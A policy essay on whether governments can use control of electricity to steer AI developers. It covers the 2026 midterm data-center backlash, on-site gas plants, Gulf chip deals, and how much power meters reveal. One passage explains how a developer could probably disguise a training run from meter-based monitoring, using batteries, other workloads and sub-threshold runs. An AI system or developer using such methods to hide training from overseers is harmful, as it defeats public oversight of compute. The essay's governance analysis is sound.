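Governments have used electricity as a tool of foreign policy mostly by providing loans and equipment for large dams. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted to build a high dam at Aswan to store the Nile's flood and generate power. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered grants of about $70 million for the first stage, and the World Bank was ready to lend $200 million if the two countries took part.

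On July 19, 1956, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, withdrew the offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam. He cited doubts about whether Egypt could afford its share. But Egypt had also bought Soviet-bloc weapons and recognized communist China, and members of Congress from cotton-growing states did not want to help a competitor. Britain then withdrew its offer too, and the World Bank's loan lapsed.

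A week later Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal Company and said its tolls would pay for the dam. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn, then withdrew under American and Soviet pressure. The Soviet Union agreed to finance the first stage of the dam in 1958 and the second in 1960. It lent a total of about $325 million and sent engineers and turbines. Egypt completed the 2,100 MW dam in 1970.

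Washington's threat failed because Nasser had another lender. The refusal delayed Egypt by perhaps three years, and the United States lost a good deal of influence in the Middle East. Washington seems to have learned from this, since fear of repeating the Aswan episode was one reason President Kennedy backed Ghana's dam at Akosombo in 1961.

The Soviet Union did not gain lasting control either. In 1972, two years after the dam was finished, Egypt expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers. The turbines kept running, so Moscow had little it could take back.

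### Data centers in the November 2026 elections

Data centers became an issue in several American elections in 2025. Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission in a campaign about rising bills (Denning, 2025, *We Need to Uberize the Power Grid for AI*). Fortune (2025) cautioned that there were no exit polls to show whether people had voted with data centers in mind.

The issue had become much larger by the midterms of November 3, 2026. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. *Democrats' midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (Jassem,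 2026) reports that the states where governorships changed hands had 37 percent of the country's planned data center capacity.

In *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, Data Center Watch (2026) examined what 393 newly elected members of Congress and 34 governors had said about data centers. These counts use preliminary results from the day after the election.

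| Position | Members of Congress | Governors |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban or moratorium at some level of government | 61 | 12 |
| Supports regulation or conditions | 246 | 20 |
| On record only through a vote on a House bill to protect ratepayers | 68 | – |
| Supports development without restrictions | 3 | – |
| No clear position | 15 | 2 |

The middle category is broad enough to include a governor who only wants data centers to pay for their own power lines, so the 78 percent total in Congress for "regulation or restrictions" shows a shift in attitude more than agreement on policy. The parties still differ on harsher steps. About half of the elected Democratic governors supported a ban or moratorium, but New Hampshire's Kelly Ayotte was the only Republican who did.

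Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures that day and favored limiting data centers in 40 of them. The table groups the measures listed in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*.

| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some, such as large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Passed |
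| Require zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Allow data centers on certain land, or keep a village's negotiating terms | 6 | Failed |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

These places are not a fair sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a project or a group of opponents is already there. Still, some of the margins were very large. In June, Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86 percent to 14, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026), even though at least one project there was nearly ready to build.

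### The part played by electricity bills

Few people based their vote on data centers alone. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Data centers mattered mostly because candidates linked them to the cost of living.

Residential electricity costs rose about 5 percent nationwide in the year before the election, but 12 percent in Ohio and 16 percent in Maine, according to ABC News' *Ahead of midterms, backlash grows over soaring electricity bills* (2026). In October, 57 percent of Americans said their utilities were unaffordable, up from 45 percent in February.

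Data centers are only one cause of rising electricity bills. Utilities are also replacing old equipment and complying with state and local rules, and ABC News describes the evidence on data centers as mixed and dependent on the community. A voter in Maine, which has few large data centers, may be blaming them for an increase with other causes. Bills could therefore keep rising even if a governor pauses data center construction to lower them.

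Candidates changed their positions quickly when they saw what voters wanted. Wisconsin's governor-elect, David Crowley, at first opposed any moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. He also promised to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. After the election, he told the Associated Press about ideas for new rules, including disclosure of water and energy use, proof of community support, and protection for other customers' bills, but he did not mention rules for AI models.

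### State legislatures stop offering incentives

Legislators had shifted away from data center incentives before the election. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) compared two sets of data center bills from statehouses and Congress. Of the 308 bills compiled in the summer of 2025, 32 percent would have created or increased incentives. A year later, the share was 11 percent of 473 bills, and some of those incentives were for things like capturing waste heat.

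By the end of July 2026, states had enacted 47 measures from the second set. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut back existing incentives, and twelve ordered studies or data collection. Only two increased incentives, both from April 2025.

Bernard, who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, found that many activists oppose data centers partly because they dislike AI itself, but that this concern is almost absent from state bills. In Congress, at least 13 of 43 bills mentioned AI in their titles, and one would halt construction until the country has AI safety laws, but none had become law. The gap between activists' concerns and state bills is good evidence that electricity politics leads lawmakers to focus on local costs. State lawmakers may still care about AI, because they can regulate models in separate laws, and some have.

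### The argument that China will win

The strongest political argument for building quickly is national competition. In its AI plan of July 2025, the White House warned that American energy capacity had stagnated since the 1970s while China rapidly expanded its grid. That October, OpenAI told the administration that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW. OpenAI asked for a national effort to build 100 GW a year.

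More than four-fifths of China's additions were solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than the same capacity of gas or nuclear plants, so the comparison overstates the gap. But the gap is real, since China's electricity use grew by more than 600 TWh in 2024, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. Even so, Chinese developers had fewer of the best chips, which probably held them back more than the extra power helped them.

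Officials who make this argument weaken their own bargaining position, because developers will doubt that they would ever refuse power over a safety dispute.

The argument has persuaded the White House more than it has persuaded voters. Only three of the 393 members of Congress in Data Center Watch's count supported development without also supporting some restriction. If the new Congress acts on those positions, developers could face legislators who want conditions on construction, even though the president wants it to move quickly. Developers would then have a strong reason to accept federal rules on costs before states write harsher ones.

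### Trading chips for influence in the Gulf

Governments now use data centers in foreign policy much as they once used dams. In May 2025 President Trump and the leaders of the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for the Emirati company G42 to build a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments reportedly discussed exports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centers and to tighten its controls on access to the technology.

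In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. G42 had begun removing Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

These conditions count partly against the prediction because they go well beyond bills and jobs. They cover where chips go, who can use them and which foreign suppliers a company may deal with, but they do not set standards for how a model behaves. The United States also got them by controlling chips. The Gulf governments contributed electricity, and they had bargaining power because they could offer land and gigawatts of supply sooner than most American utilities could.

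Supporters of the deals argued that if America refused, the Gulf states would buy from China. Dulles's critics would have recognized the argument. In 2025 the threat was weaker than Nasser's had been, because Huawei could not make enough advanced chips even for Chinese customers. It will become stronger if Chinese production catches up.

Chips also give the exporter more lasting influence than a dam does. Egypt could send the Soviet advisers home and still keep the dam's electricity. A data center in Abu Dhabi will need new chips within about five years, and its owner will have to apply for new export licenses. Washington could then add conditions it left out the first time, such as independent testing of the models trained at the data center.

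### Why elected officials seldom ask about models

Politicians are rewarded mostly for actions voters can see. Greenwood reports that on November 10, a week after the election, Boise's council paused "mega data centers" in the city, although no one had applied to build one. The city gave up almost nothing, and its leaders could show that they had acted. A rule on model testing would take a lot of work to write and be hard to enforce, and if it worked, voters would not see the accident it prevented.

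The first legislative sessions of the governors who took strong positions in 2026 will be a good test of this prediction. It would fail if several of them made grid connections or tax breaks conditional on how developers test or secure their models, then defended those conditions in their next campaigns. A few speeches about dangerous AI during a dispute over a substation would not refute it.

Politicians could also abuse greater discretion to attach such terms. Indian state governments sent extra power to marginal seats and to their own side. An American official who could decide case by case which developers were responsible enough to connect to the grid could favor donors or punish a company that had criticized the administration, and justify either decision on AI safety grounds.

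The Gulf deals have already raised this suspicion. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had used a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto firm for a $2 billion investment, around the time of the chip negotiations. The newspaper found no evidence that one deal was offered in exchange for the other, and the White House denied any connection. Because the negotiations were private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the deals were linked.

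The usual remedy is to limit discretion. Baskaran and colleagues suggest giving managers of Indian utilities longer terms and letting a wider group appoint them. In the United States, the ban on undue discrimination already limits favoritism by utilities, but it also protects careless developers. A law that made grid connection depend on an independent agency's certificate would leave less room for favoritism than case-by-case decisions.

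Public pressure can still lead to conditions on data centers, and it helped bring about the White House pledge on electricity costs and the new rates for large customers in Ohio and Virginia. Two days after the midterms, OpenAI published a list of commitments to communities near its data centers and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Associated Press that the industry should expect winning candidates to try to keep their promises of moratoriums, and warned of lost tax revenue.

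So far the public has mostly asked about water, noise and bills, and has started to get concessions on them, but it might ask for more. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that most Americans think AI is bad for society. Opposing data center construction was enough for candidates to win in 2026, and it is much simpler than using that sentiment to put conditions on electricity. A candidate who wanted to set such conditions would need a specific demand, such as outside testing before a new campus can run at full capacity, and an agency able to check compliance.

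## Generating power on site or building elsewhere

If a government puts conditions on a grid connection, developers can avoid them by generating their own power, building somewhere else, or finding ways to train and run models with less electricity. Each option reduces the government's leverage.

A century ago, American factories could generate their own electricity or buy it, and most bought it once utilities offered a better deal. If data centers behave the same way, on-site power will weaken governments' control over the buildout mainly while grid connections are slow.

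### When factories made their own electricity

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. In 1909, motors drove about a quarter of factory machinery, and 64 percent of motor capacity ran on electricity the factories generated themselves. Ten years later, 57 percent of motor capacity ran on electricity from utilities. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives the longer record.

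| Year | Motors on the factory's own power (million horsepower) | Motors on purchased power (million horsepower) | Share on the factory's own power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 63% |
| 1904 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 72% |
| 1909 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 1919 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 43% |
| 1929 | 12.1 | 21.8 | 36% |
| 1954 | 19.5 | 74.6 | 21% |

Utilities beat on-site generation partly because of the steam turbine, which became much cheaper per megawatt as it got larger. By Devine's figures, a typical factory's steam engine and generator turned 7 to 9 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. Detroit Edison, a better-than-average utility, delivered about 14 percent in 1922, after line losses. Large factories could buy turbines too, but few needed one big enough to match a utility's costs.

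Utilities could also provide reliable power more cheaply. A factory powered by one generator needed a second to keep running if the first failed. A utility with 20 generators of equal size could cover the failure of any one of them by adding a twenty-first. It could also use the same equipment to run factories by day and light homes in the evening.

Power usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a factory's production costs, so owners cared more about how electricity affected output. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power. AI developers now give speed a similar priority over the cost of power.

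Few owners scrapped a working power plant to buy electricity from a utility. The shift to utility power came mostly from new factories and small firms that could not afford their own generators. A data center that builds a gas plant today may likewise keep using it for years after a grid connection becomes available.

### Data centers return to self-generation

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centers, totaling over 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The research firm Cleanview counts 4.9 GW in operation and 15.8 GW under construction. Early in the year, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* had listed plans for only 56 GW.

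Other counts are higher. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF found proposals for 165 GW in the United States and 181 GW worldwide. Global Energy Monitor counted 189 GW at midyear, but the report's author told Axios it was nearly impossible to tell which projects were realistic (*A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming*, 2026). SemiAnalysis counts only binding equipment orders and still finds 75 GW.

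Construction has gone faster than some forecasts predicted. In June, Thomas warned in *Bypassing the Grid* that permit delays could hold operating capacity to 5 GW at the end of 2027. Capacity had nearly reached that level a year early, though better tracking may explain part of the increase. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that between June and October, Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer of on-site gas power to one of the largest.

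The most efficient gas turbines have long waiting lists, so developers are buying almost anything else that can generate power.

| Equipment | Advantage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines on trailers | The maker says it can install one in 14 days | xAI's campuses in and near Memphis |
| Small turbines based on jet engines | Faster to install than large turbines | 29 units, nearly 1 GW, ordered for Crusoe's sites, including Abilene |
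| Gas piston engines | One failure removes only a few megawatts | 620 engines planned at Stargate Frontier, Texas |
| Fuel cells | About 92 percent less nitrogen oxide pollution than turbines | Up to 2.45 GW planned at Project Jupiter, New Mexico |
| Engines from old Boeing 747s | No need to wait for a new turbine | 13 units planned at Crusoe's Goodnight campus, Texas |

Many sites add batteries, because a training run's demand can change faster than an engine or turbine can respond.

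### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI made on-site power popular. Getting power from the utility in Memphis would have taken years, so in June 2024 xAI began bringing in gas generators on trailers. It powered its first chips by early September, about four months after starting work on the site.

The company ran turbines there for about a year without an air permit. County officials considered them temporary equipment, exempt for up to 364 days. In June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. About two weeks later the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, and environmental groups appealed. The Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that portable turbines of this kind need permits.

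By then xAI had also put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Its two campuses were running 1,498 MW of turbines by mid-2026, according to Thomas. Newsroom America reports that the legal battles were still going on in November. At that point xAI's first Memphis chips were more than two years into a useful life of about five years. Regulators had the authority to stop the turbines in 2024 but didn't use it, so xAI would keep the time it had gained even if it later lost in court and had to pay.

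### What on-site power still needs from government

As with building permits, one part of a state government can welcome a project while another part holds it up. New Mexico passed a law in 2025 that exempted private power systems from its renewable energy requirements. The state later blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to Project Jupiter, an Oracle and OpenAI campus, and Thomas expects the project to miss its 2027 opening date.

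The plant also needs an air permit. The cloud company Nebius has struggled to get one for a 400 MW gas plant in Vineland, New Jersey. Nebius must deliver computing capacity there to Microsoft in nine installments, seven of which depend on the plant, so a state air regulator can delay most of a $17.4 billion contract. But air regulators' job is to limit pollution, and so far pressure on these projects has led to cleaner equipment. Project Jupiter replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells partly because residents objected, which did not affect how OpenAI trains its models.

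Some states have given up much of this leverage. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process for power plants that serve a single site, with no public hearing and no required consultation with local officials. Texas has moved in the other direction. If its regulators enforce the pauses on both grid connections and environmental permits, a new data center there can't get around the pause on grid connections by building a gas plant.

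Most developers still want a grid connection later, at least for backup. Meta's campus in El Paso, Texas, will run on its own 366 MW gas plant for five years, after which the local utility will probably connect it. In PJM's territory, a site that generates its own power must pay for the backup it reserves or disconnect from the grid entirely, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains. A disconnected site must own enough spare generators to cover breakdowns, a problem that factories solved by joining the grid.

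### Is on-site power worth the extra cost?

If on-site power costs $60 per megawatt-hour more than grid power, a 1 GW campus running continuously would pay about $0.53 billion extra a year. If opening a year earlier earns the developer $3 billion after costs, that would cover the extra expense for 5.7 years, about as long as the chips last.

The $3 billion figure is plausible. Microsoft's contract with Nebius works out to $11.6 million per megawatt a year, or $11.6 billion for 1 GW. On the earlier figures for a 1 GW campus, the chips lose $7 billion of value a year. Another $20 billion of buildings and equipment would lose about $1.3 billion a year if it lasted 15 years. Grid power at $60 per megawatt-hour costs about $0.5 billion a year. That leaves about $2.7 billion, though staff and interest would take a good part of it.

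The extra cost of on-site power is harder to estimate. In May 2026 Nebius agreed to pay the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy up to $2.6 billion over ten years. If all of that is for the first phase, which guarantees about 250 MW, the price is $119 per megawatt-hour. That probably excludes gas, which would bring the premium over $60 grid power closer to $90 than $60.

The table gives the number of years of higher power costs that a one-year head start would pay for.

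| Value of opening 1 GW a year earlier | $30 premium per megawatt-hour | $60 premium | $90 premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (a weak AI market) | 3.8 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| $3 billion | 11.4 years | 5.7 years | 3.8 years |
| $5.4 billion (the Carnegie estimate, scaled up) | 20.5 years | 10.3 years | 6.8 years |
| $11 billion (the chips have already arrived) | 41.9 years | 20.9 years | 14.0 years |

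The figure in the last row is so high because a developer with chips in storage is still losing money on them while it waits, and therefore gives up nearly all the revenue.

A state can demand much less by threatening delay if the developer can generate power on site. A developer that would lose $3 billion from a one-year delay, and has no other source of power, should accept terms that cost it up to $3 billion. If it can rent generators for the year at a premium of $60 per megawatt-hour, it should accept terms that cost up to $0.53 billion, less than a fifth as much. A state that can refuse the connection permanently has more leverage, because the developer would have to keep paying the premium, which comes to $2.6 billion over five years.

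These figures assume that the on-site plant opens on time. In New Jersey, Nebius may end up with both the expensive power and the delay. The figures also depend on high prices for computing. If those prices slumped, more developers would wait for the grid, and utilities would regain some leverage while fewer companies wanted to connect.

### Moving to another state or country

Companies have long moved to find electricity. After the Niagara Falls hydroelectric station opened in 1895, plants including the country's largest nut and bolt factory located nearby to use its power. Companies can choose where to put data centers even more freely, because a data center's product travels over fiber-optic cable.

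Moving within the United States is usually easier, but a developer that also wants to generate its own power has fewer places to go. Five states account for 83 percent of the on-site capacity that Thomas counted in June. Texas leads by a wide margin because it has abundant gas and many pipelines and, until this year, had permissive regulators. If Texas and a few other gas-producing states adopted similar conditions, avoiding the conditions would become expensive.

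Building abroad is harder, though staffing is not much of an obstacle. OpenAI's researchers work mostly in San Francisco, while many of its chips are in Abilene, Texas. Distance also matters little for most uses. A round trip through fiber between New York and Abu Dhabi takes at least 110 milliseconds, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer. Chips working on the same training run need much faster links to one another, but a single campus in any country can provide them.

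Security concerns and export rules do more to keep American developers from building abroad. A company that keeps its best model in another country has to trust that country's government not to copy or seize it. In many countries it also needs US export licenses for the best chips, so the US government keeps some control over a developer that moves its computing abroad to escape American electricity rules. Most have stayed in the United States so far, and more than 90 percent of the gas capacity in BloombergNEF's count is for American projects.

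China has less control over its companies' computing abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad for chips rather than electricity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that they were training models in Southeast Asian data centers to use Nvidia chips.

### Training models with less power

A developer can also try to do more with the electricity it has. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

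That amount of training can stay under the 50 MW threshold in New York's permitting pause. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 percent of its peak speed and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 97 gigawatt-hours, though newer chips would use less. Spread over 100 days, 97 gigawatt-hours is an average of about 40 MW.

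Anthropic now recommends that AI laws for large developers apply from 10²⁵ training operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the same assumptions, training a model at that threshold needs only 4 MW for 100 days. No grid operator would notice such a load, so a government cannot rely on electricity to find or stop every model it wants to regulate.

A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the disclosure covers most of Anthropic's models and that its largest may have used considerably more. A model's training total also leaves out experiments and serving customers. Better algorithms have not reduced Anthropic's demand for data centers. Its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per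 year*).

By a rough calculation, a developer that could not add computing because of a freeze on new power might keep a little over half of its usual progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a developer also gets four times as much computing, the combined gain is 24-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, of which algorithms account for 2.6. Without additional computing, the developer would probably fall short of even that algorithmic gain, because researchers need computing to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Rivals with more power could use many of the same algorithmic improvements and pull ahead.

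A developer that cannot get more electricity can therefore still train a dangerous model, but it will struggle to serve hundreds of millions of users or keep up with rivals that have more electricity. Control over electricity thus gives governments more leverage over a developer's growth than over whether it can train any single model.

### How much leverage each government keeps

| Developer's option | City or county | US state | National government |
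|---|---|---|---|
| Generate power on site | Often keeps control of zoning | Loses much of its leverage over grid connections but keeps air permits and some control of pipelines | Keeps most of its leverage if it enforces its own pollution and pipeline rules |
| Build elsewhere in the country | Loses nearly all its leverage over new projects | Loses much of it, unless other large states set similar terms | Loses nothing |
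| Build abroad | Loses little more | Loses little more | The United States keeps control of chip exports; a small country loses most of its leverage |
| Use less power | Cannot reliably stop one model | Cannot reliably stop one model | Cannot reliably stop one model through electricity, but can still slow a developer's growth |

Texas has more leverage than most states because it has cheap gas and a large share of planned capacity. The United States is in the strongest position of any national government, but its advantage comes largely from chips.

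Governments at every level would regain some leverage if utilities connected new customers faster. A developer that can get grid power within a year has little reason to buy an expensive gas plant, so it would lose more if the government withdrew the offer of grid power.

The factory record suggests that most data centers will eventually choose the grid for the same reasons factories did. That prediction would be wrong if developers kept building new campuses that ran entirely on their own power even when utilities offered prompt, firm connections at ordinary prices. The view that cities have little leverage would need revising if a large developer that had not started building accepted a city's costly terms despite having a comparable site elsewhere.

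## What control of power can make an AI developer do

A government that controls the grid could stop an AI developer from growing if the developer cannot generate its own power or build elsewhere. But the government might want something more specific, such as a safety test before the developer releases a model. It can refuse, price, meter or interrupt electricity, and these methods work well for some aims and hardly at all for others.

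During the Second World War, the supply of electricity from the Columbia River limited how much aluminum the American Northwest could make. The federal War Production Board controlled what the aluminum was used for by allocating the metal itself. If AI follows the same pattern, control of electricity will affect how much compute companies build and help officials find it, while rules about AI models will come from other laws.

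### The case for energy as a decisive lever

Policy researchers often name data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI. In *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model*, Gao, Mittal and colleagues (2025) add energy, along with people and organizations. They argue that governments already regulate the energy supply and can approve, restrict or change energy projects. They expect energy to become "a decisive factor" in AI's progress, but found that neither the European Union nor China regulated AI's energy use as of June 2024.

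The argument is especially strong for American developers. A company that buys chips for use inside the United States generally needs no federal license, but it needs a utility's agreement to connect a large data center to the grid, and usually several permits. The agencies, meters and legal procedures for regulating power already exist. Power plants are also much harder to move secretly than chips, and officials can stop construction without knowing how to evaluate an AI model.

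Gao and colleagues take some of their evidence from executives such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who described electricity as the current or next bottleneck. These executives had an interest in getting more power plants built, though the rush to buy gas turbines since then suggests they were right. But a shortage of electricity slows careful and careless developers alike, so to make one developer test a model, a government has to treat developers differently according to what they do.

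### How electricity compares with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a lot of power. Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies.

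They rate compute high on all four properties. They rate algorithms medium on two and low on detectability and excludability, since anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost. The ratings are judgments, but the reasons behind them are mostly physical. Electricity also has some of the four properties.

| Property | Compute, as rated by Sastry and colleagues | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | High for a large site on the grid; lower for one that generates its own power |
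| Excludable | High | High for a whole site; low for one tenant |
| Quantifiable | High | High for the electricity itself; low for the computing it supports |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | High locally, where one utility has a monopoly; low nationally |

The most important difference between controlling power and controlling computing access is how selectively each can shut out users. Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip's owner could keep someone from using it by unplugging it, but would normally block that person's network access instead. A cloud company can lock out one customer without affecting the others, while a utility usually has to cut off everyone at the site.

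The supply of chips is also much more concentrated than the supply of power. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips, the kind that most developers use for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips. A government with influence over those two companies can affect developers almost everywhere. The United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, and influence over one of them affects only the data centers in that utility's territory.

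### What an electricity meter can reveal

A meter at a data center's substation measures how much power the whole site draws, which gives a rough idea of how many chips it might hold. A 100 MW site could run about 71,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or about 50,000 of the newer Blackwell chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast, so the site would do about 1.75 times as much computing with Blackwells as with H100s, for the same meter reading. The estimate is less accurate if the site also does ordinary cloud work, such as email and databases. Sastry and colleagues say that most data centers host some work unrelated to AI.

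Electricity meters provide only weak evidence of what the chips are doing, and a developer could probably disguise a training run. A training run's demand can jump within a second, while demand from users rises during the day and falls at night. An engineer with fast instruments might recognize a large training run at a site that does nothing else. But billing meters typically record use every 15 minutes or every hour, and operators install batteries to smooth out the jumps. Developers also fill quiet hours with other work, which evens out the daily pattern. Much of today's training consists of a model generating answers to be scored, which uses chips much as serving customers does.

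The name on the electricity bill may not identify the AI developer. At the New Carlisle site, it would be Amazon's, not Anthropic's, and Amazon's records would be more useful than the utility's. For example, a cloud company's records might show that one customer rented 30,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the threshold that Anthropic recommends for AI laws. The electricity meter would show only that 42 MW was used somewhere on the site.

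President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act mostly speeds up permits. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and grid upgrades, and it requires utilities to report their sales to data centers separately (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026). It treats AI sites and Bitcoin mines alike (EconoTimes, *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). That is sensible in a law about grid costs, because an AI site and a Bitcoin mine of the same size need similar power lines.

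On the day Trump signed the act, the Senate passed an amendment that would exempt data centers from paying for grid upgrades if they mainly provide internet access or other communications services. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the act, warned that the exemption might cover all cloud services and AI chatbots (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). That reading may be too broad. But to apply the exemption, an official would have to find out what a data center's computers were doing, which can't be determined from an electricity meter. The House is likely to vote on the amendment on December 8.

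### Matching the means to the aim

| Aim | Refusing power | Raising its price | Metering | Interrupting supply | What else the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow total growth | Works if it covers most sites and on-site power | Works only at very high prices | No effect | Works, but wastes chips | A national limit on new capacity |
| Find large compute | No help | No help | Finds sites but not tenants | No help | Reports from data center owners and cloud companies |
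| Require safety tests or security | Possible penalty | Weak penalty | No help | Possible penalty | A standard and an agency to judge compliance |
| Choose who may train frontier models | Weak, because developers can rent elsewhere | Weak | No help | Weak | A license for the developer |
| Direct how people use models | No help | No help | No help | No help | Rules for developers and cloud companies |

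### Slowing growth and finding large sites

Congress could slow the whole buildout by limiting how much new data center capacity companies may connect each year and counting sites with their own generators toward the limit. A state can't do this alone, because developers would build in other states. Even a national limit would take about two years to have much effect, and models would keep improving through better algorithms in the meantime.

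BAAJA may make it harder for a future president to slow data center construction. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, reports that the legislation makes federal permits harder for later administrations to withdraw, which would leave a president with less control over projects that already had them.

Higher electricity prices would have much less effect than a limit. One of the act's sponsors, Senator Martin Heinrich, cites an estimate that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, $35 billion more than under current policy. That is $5.5 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. A tax on a 1 GW campus would have to be about $123 per megawatt-hour, twice the price of power in the earlier examples, for five years to cost the developer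 as much as a one-year delay. If a government wanted to impose a cost that large, a tax would be better than a delay because the public would get the money.

Interrupting power at existing data centers would slow AI sooner than refusing new connections. But cutting computing by a fifth at a 1 GW campus would waste about $1.4 billion worth of chips a year. American utilities interrupt customers' power to protect the grid. Doing so to slow AI would require a new law.

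Utility records are most useful for finding large computing sites. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers drew more than 100 MW in 2023. Inspectors could have visited all of them. There are more now, but the list is still short enough to inspect. Air permits and gas deliveries would help locate sites that generate their own power.

To learn who was training models at those sites, a government would need a law requiring owners to list their chips and tenants, and requiring cloud companies to report large training runs. Sastry and colleagues discuss such reporting, as well as an international registry of chips. Reports from cloud companies would also reveal when a developer split its work among several smaller sites, which utility records would probably miss.

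### Testing models, choosing developers and directing use

A government could withhold electricity from a developer that refused to test a model or protect it from theft. It would need a testing or security standard and someone competent to judge whether the developer had met it. American rules against undue discrimination would probably stop a utility from imposing this penalty without a new law. President Biden's 2025 order avoided the problem by putting security and evaluation terms into leases of federal land.

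Security rules suit data centers better than testing rules do, because an inspector can check the guards, locks and network equipment at the site. A developer's staff can test a model from an office in another state, and the developer can copy the model to another data center within hours.

Governments can also seek access to models directly, without controlling electricity. An executive order of June 2026 gives the federal government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

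Control of electricity is also a poor way to choose which companies may train frontier models. If a state refused power to a campus that OpenAI planned to rent, OpenAI could look for another site, and the campus's owner would bear much of the loss. A license to train frontier models would apply to the developer wherever it trained. Cloud companies could check for the license before renting anyone more than a certain number of chips. The regulator would also need authority over developers such as Google and xAI, which own many of their chips.

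Electricity gives governments the least control over how people use AI. A chip's power use does not reveal whether it is answering a medical question or helping write malicious software. Sastry and colleagues point out that one copy of a model can run on relatively little compute. A server with eight H100s draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as nine American homes, and can run many capable models. Developers and cloud companies can block certain requests or suspend an account, and governments can pass laws that penalize them if they don't. These controls fail once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with a suitable server can run a copy.

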